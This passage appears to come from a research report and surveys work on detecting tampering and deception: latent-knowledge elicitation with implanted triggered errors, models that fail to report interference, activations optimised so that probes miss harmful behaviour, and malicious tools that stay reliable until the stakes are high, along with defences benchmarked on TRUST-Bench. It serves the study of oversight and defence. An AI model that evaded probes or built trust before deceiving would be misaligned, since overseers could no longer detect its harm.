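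Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the truth, and a harder, untrusted part, where they may not. In the untrusted training programs with the diamond, all three measurements are positive and the diamond is present in 40% of cases (real positives). In another 10%, all three are positive but the diamond is gone (fake positives). So when all three measurements are positive, there is a 20% chance that the diamond is gone.

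We can also calculate from the dataset's proportions how much tampering weakens the measurements as a group. When the diamond is missing, each measurement is still positive about 29% of the time, so if the measurements were independent, three positives would have a combined likelihood ratio of about 40. The actual ratio is only 6, because tampering tends to affect all three together. The researchers chose these proportions, so they don't show how common tampering is elsewhere.

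The task is to train a model to separate real positives from fake ones without showing it the truth for any untrusted case. The score is the probability that a random real positive ranks above a random fake one. Roger and colleagues tried techniques that beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the maximum score. They wrote or generated the tampering themselves, so the results may not apply to tampering that an AI discovers during training.

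Other researchers have looked for knowledge in a model's activations. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple probes, especially of the middle layers, could usually recover the right answer even when the model gave the wrong one. The result is encouraging, but the researchers had implanted the errors. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) cites an argument that censored language models are a more natural test, because the knowledge they withhold is real.

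A model can also register interference without reporting it. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) tested 19 models by altering their answers while they were still writing them. In all 19, surprisal, a measure of how improbable the model finds the text, rose after the change. Yet almost none of them reported tampering, and those that mentioned something odd attributed it to an innocent cause, such as a typo or a mistake in the user's question. Higher surprisal shows only that the text was unexpected, not that the models had identified the cause. A monitoring program could still use it to find passages to check for tampering.

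*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses a model's internal states to try to identify which of several answers the model recognises, without needing to know the correct one. To illustrate an important weakness of such methods, it cites a recent study in which researchers optimised a model's activations until probes detected none of its harmful behaviour, although the behaviour continued. Probes are sensors of a model's internal states, and training a model to pass them may teach it to alter their readings.

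### Sources that choose when to mislead

By the earlier methods for estimating reliability, a malicious tool can earn an excellent score before it first misleads the agent.

Suppose an agent thinks that 88% of new tools are good and right 99% of the time, 10% are careless and right 90% of the time, and 2% are malicious but always right until the stakes are high. It tries a tool on low-stakes questions:

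| Correct outputs in a row | Good | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| 20 | 96% | 2% | 3% |
| 100 | 94% | under 0.001% | 6% |
| 300 | 68% | under 0.001% | 32% |

A long record without errors rules out carelessness but not malice. It even raises the probability that the tool is malicious, because a good tool would probably have made an error by then. A malicious tool could avoid this suspicion by occasionally making a harmless mistake, and the record would then tell the agent almost nothing about whether the tool is malicious.

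A source's good record is stronger evidence if the source could have gained from misleading the agent earlier but didn't. The record also counts for more if the source would lose more from being caught than it would gain from one deception. An agent can help deter deception by independently checking a random fifth of the source's high-stakes outputs before acting on them. Each deceptive high-stakes output then has a 20% chance of being exposed, as long as the source can't predict which outputs the agent will check.

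Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust No Tool*, tested defences against tools that seem trustworthy at first. Their benchmark, TRUST-Bench, contains 1,970 episodes based on tasks from five existing collections. Each malicious case has a safe counterpart with a similar task and the same interface. The defence receives the results of three trial calls and a proposed final action, then must accept or reject that action.

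Their score, GuardedJoint, penalises both kinds of error. If *A* is the percentage of malicious actions that a defence accepts and *N* is the percentage of normal actions that it rejects, the score is:

$$\max(0,\; 100 - 2A - 1.5N)$$

Accepting everything, rejecting everything and tossing a coin all score zero. The researchers' own defence, VISTA-Guard, is a language model trained to judge the final action in light of the trial calls. These are some of the results on the main benchmark:

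| Defence | Malicious actions accepted | Normal actions rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA-Guard, best version | 4.2% | 5.0% | 84.2 |
| Simple text classifier, same input | 9.1% | 17.7% | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.4 as a judge | 22.2% | 80.4% | 0 |
| Two existing safeguards | 100% | 0% | 0 |

VISTA-Guard and the text classifier had an advantage over GPT-5.4 in this comparison because both learned from examples in the benchmark and GPT-5.4 didn't. In a separate test with unfamiliar tools, VISTA-Guard's score fell to 56.9, slightly above the text classifier's 50.3. In that test, VISTA-Guard accepted 2.4% of malicious actions but rejected 25.5% of normal ones.

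Even the best result would mean many false alarms if malicious tools were rare. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 of them malicious, the best version would block about 96 malicious actions and 4,995 normal ones, so only about 2% of its rejections would be correct. This could still be worthwhile if a rejection only leads to a quick check by a person.

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their episodes are constructed, with a fixed number of trial calls and no attackers who adapt to the defence. This matters because VISTA-Guard relies partly on warnings and inconsistencies during the trial calls, which a more careful attacker would try to avoid. A version trained on the final action alone rejected 89% of normal actions and scored zero.
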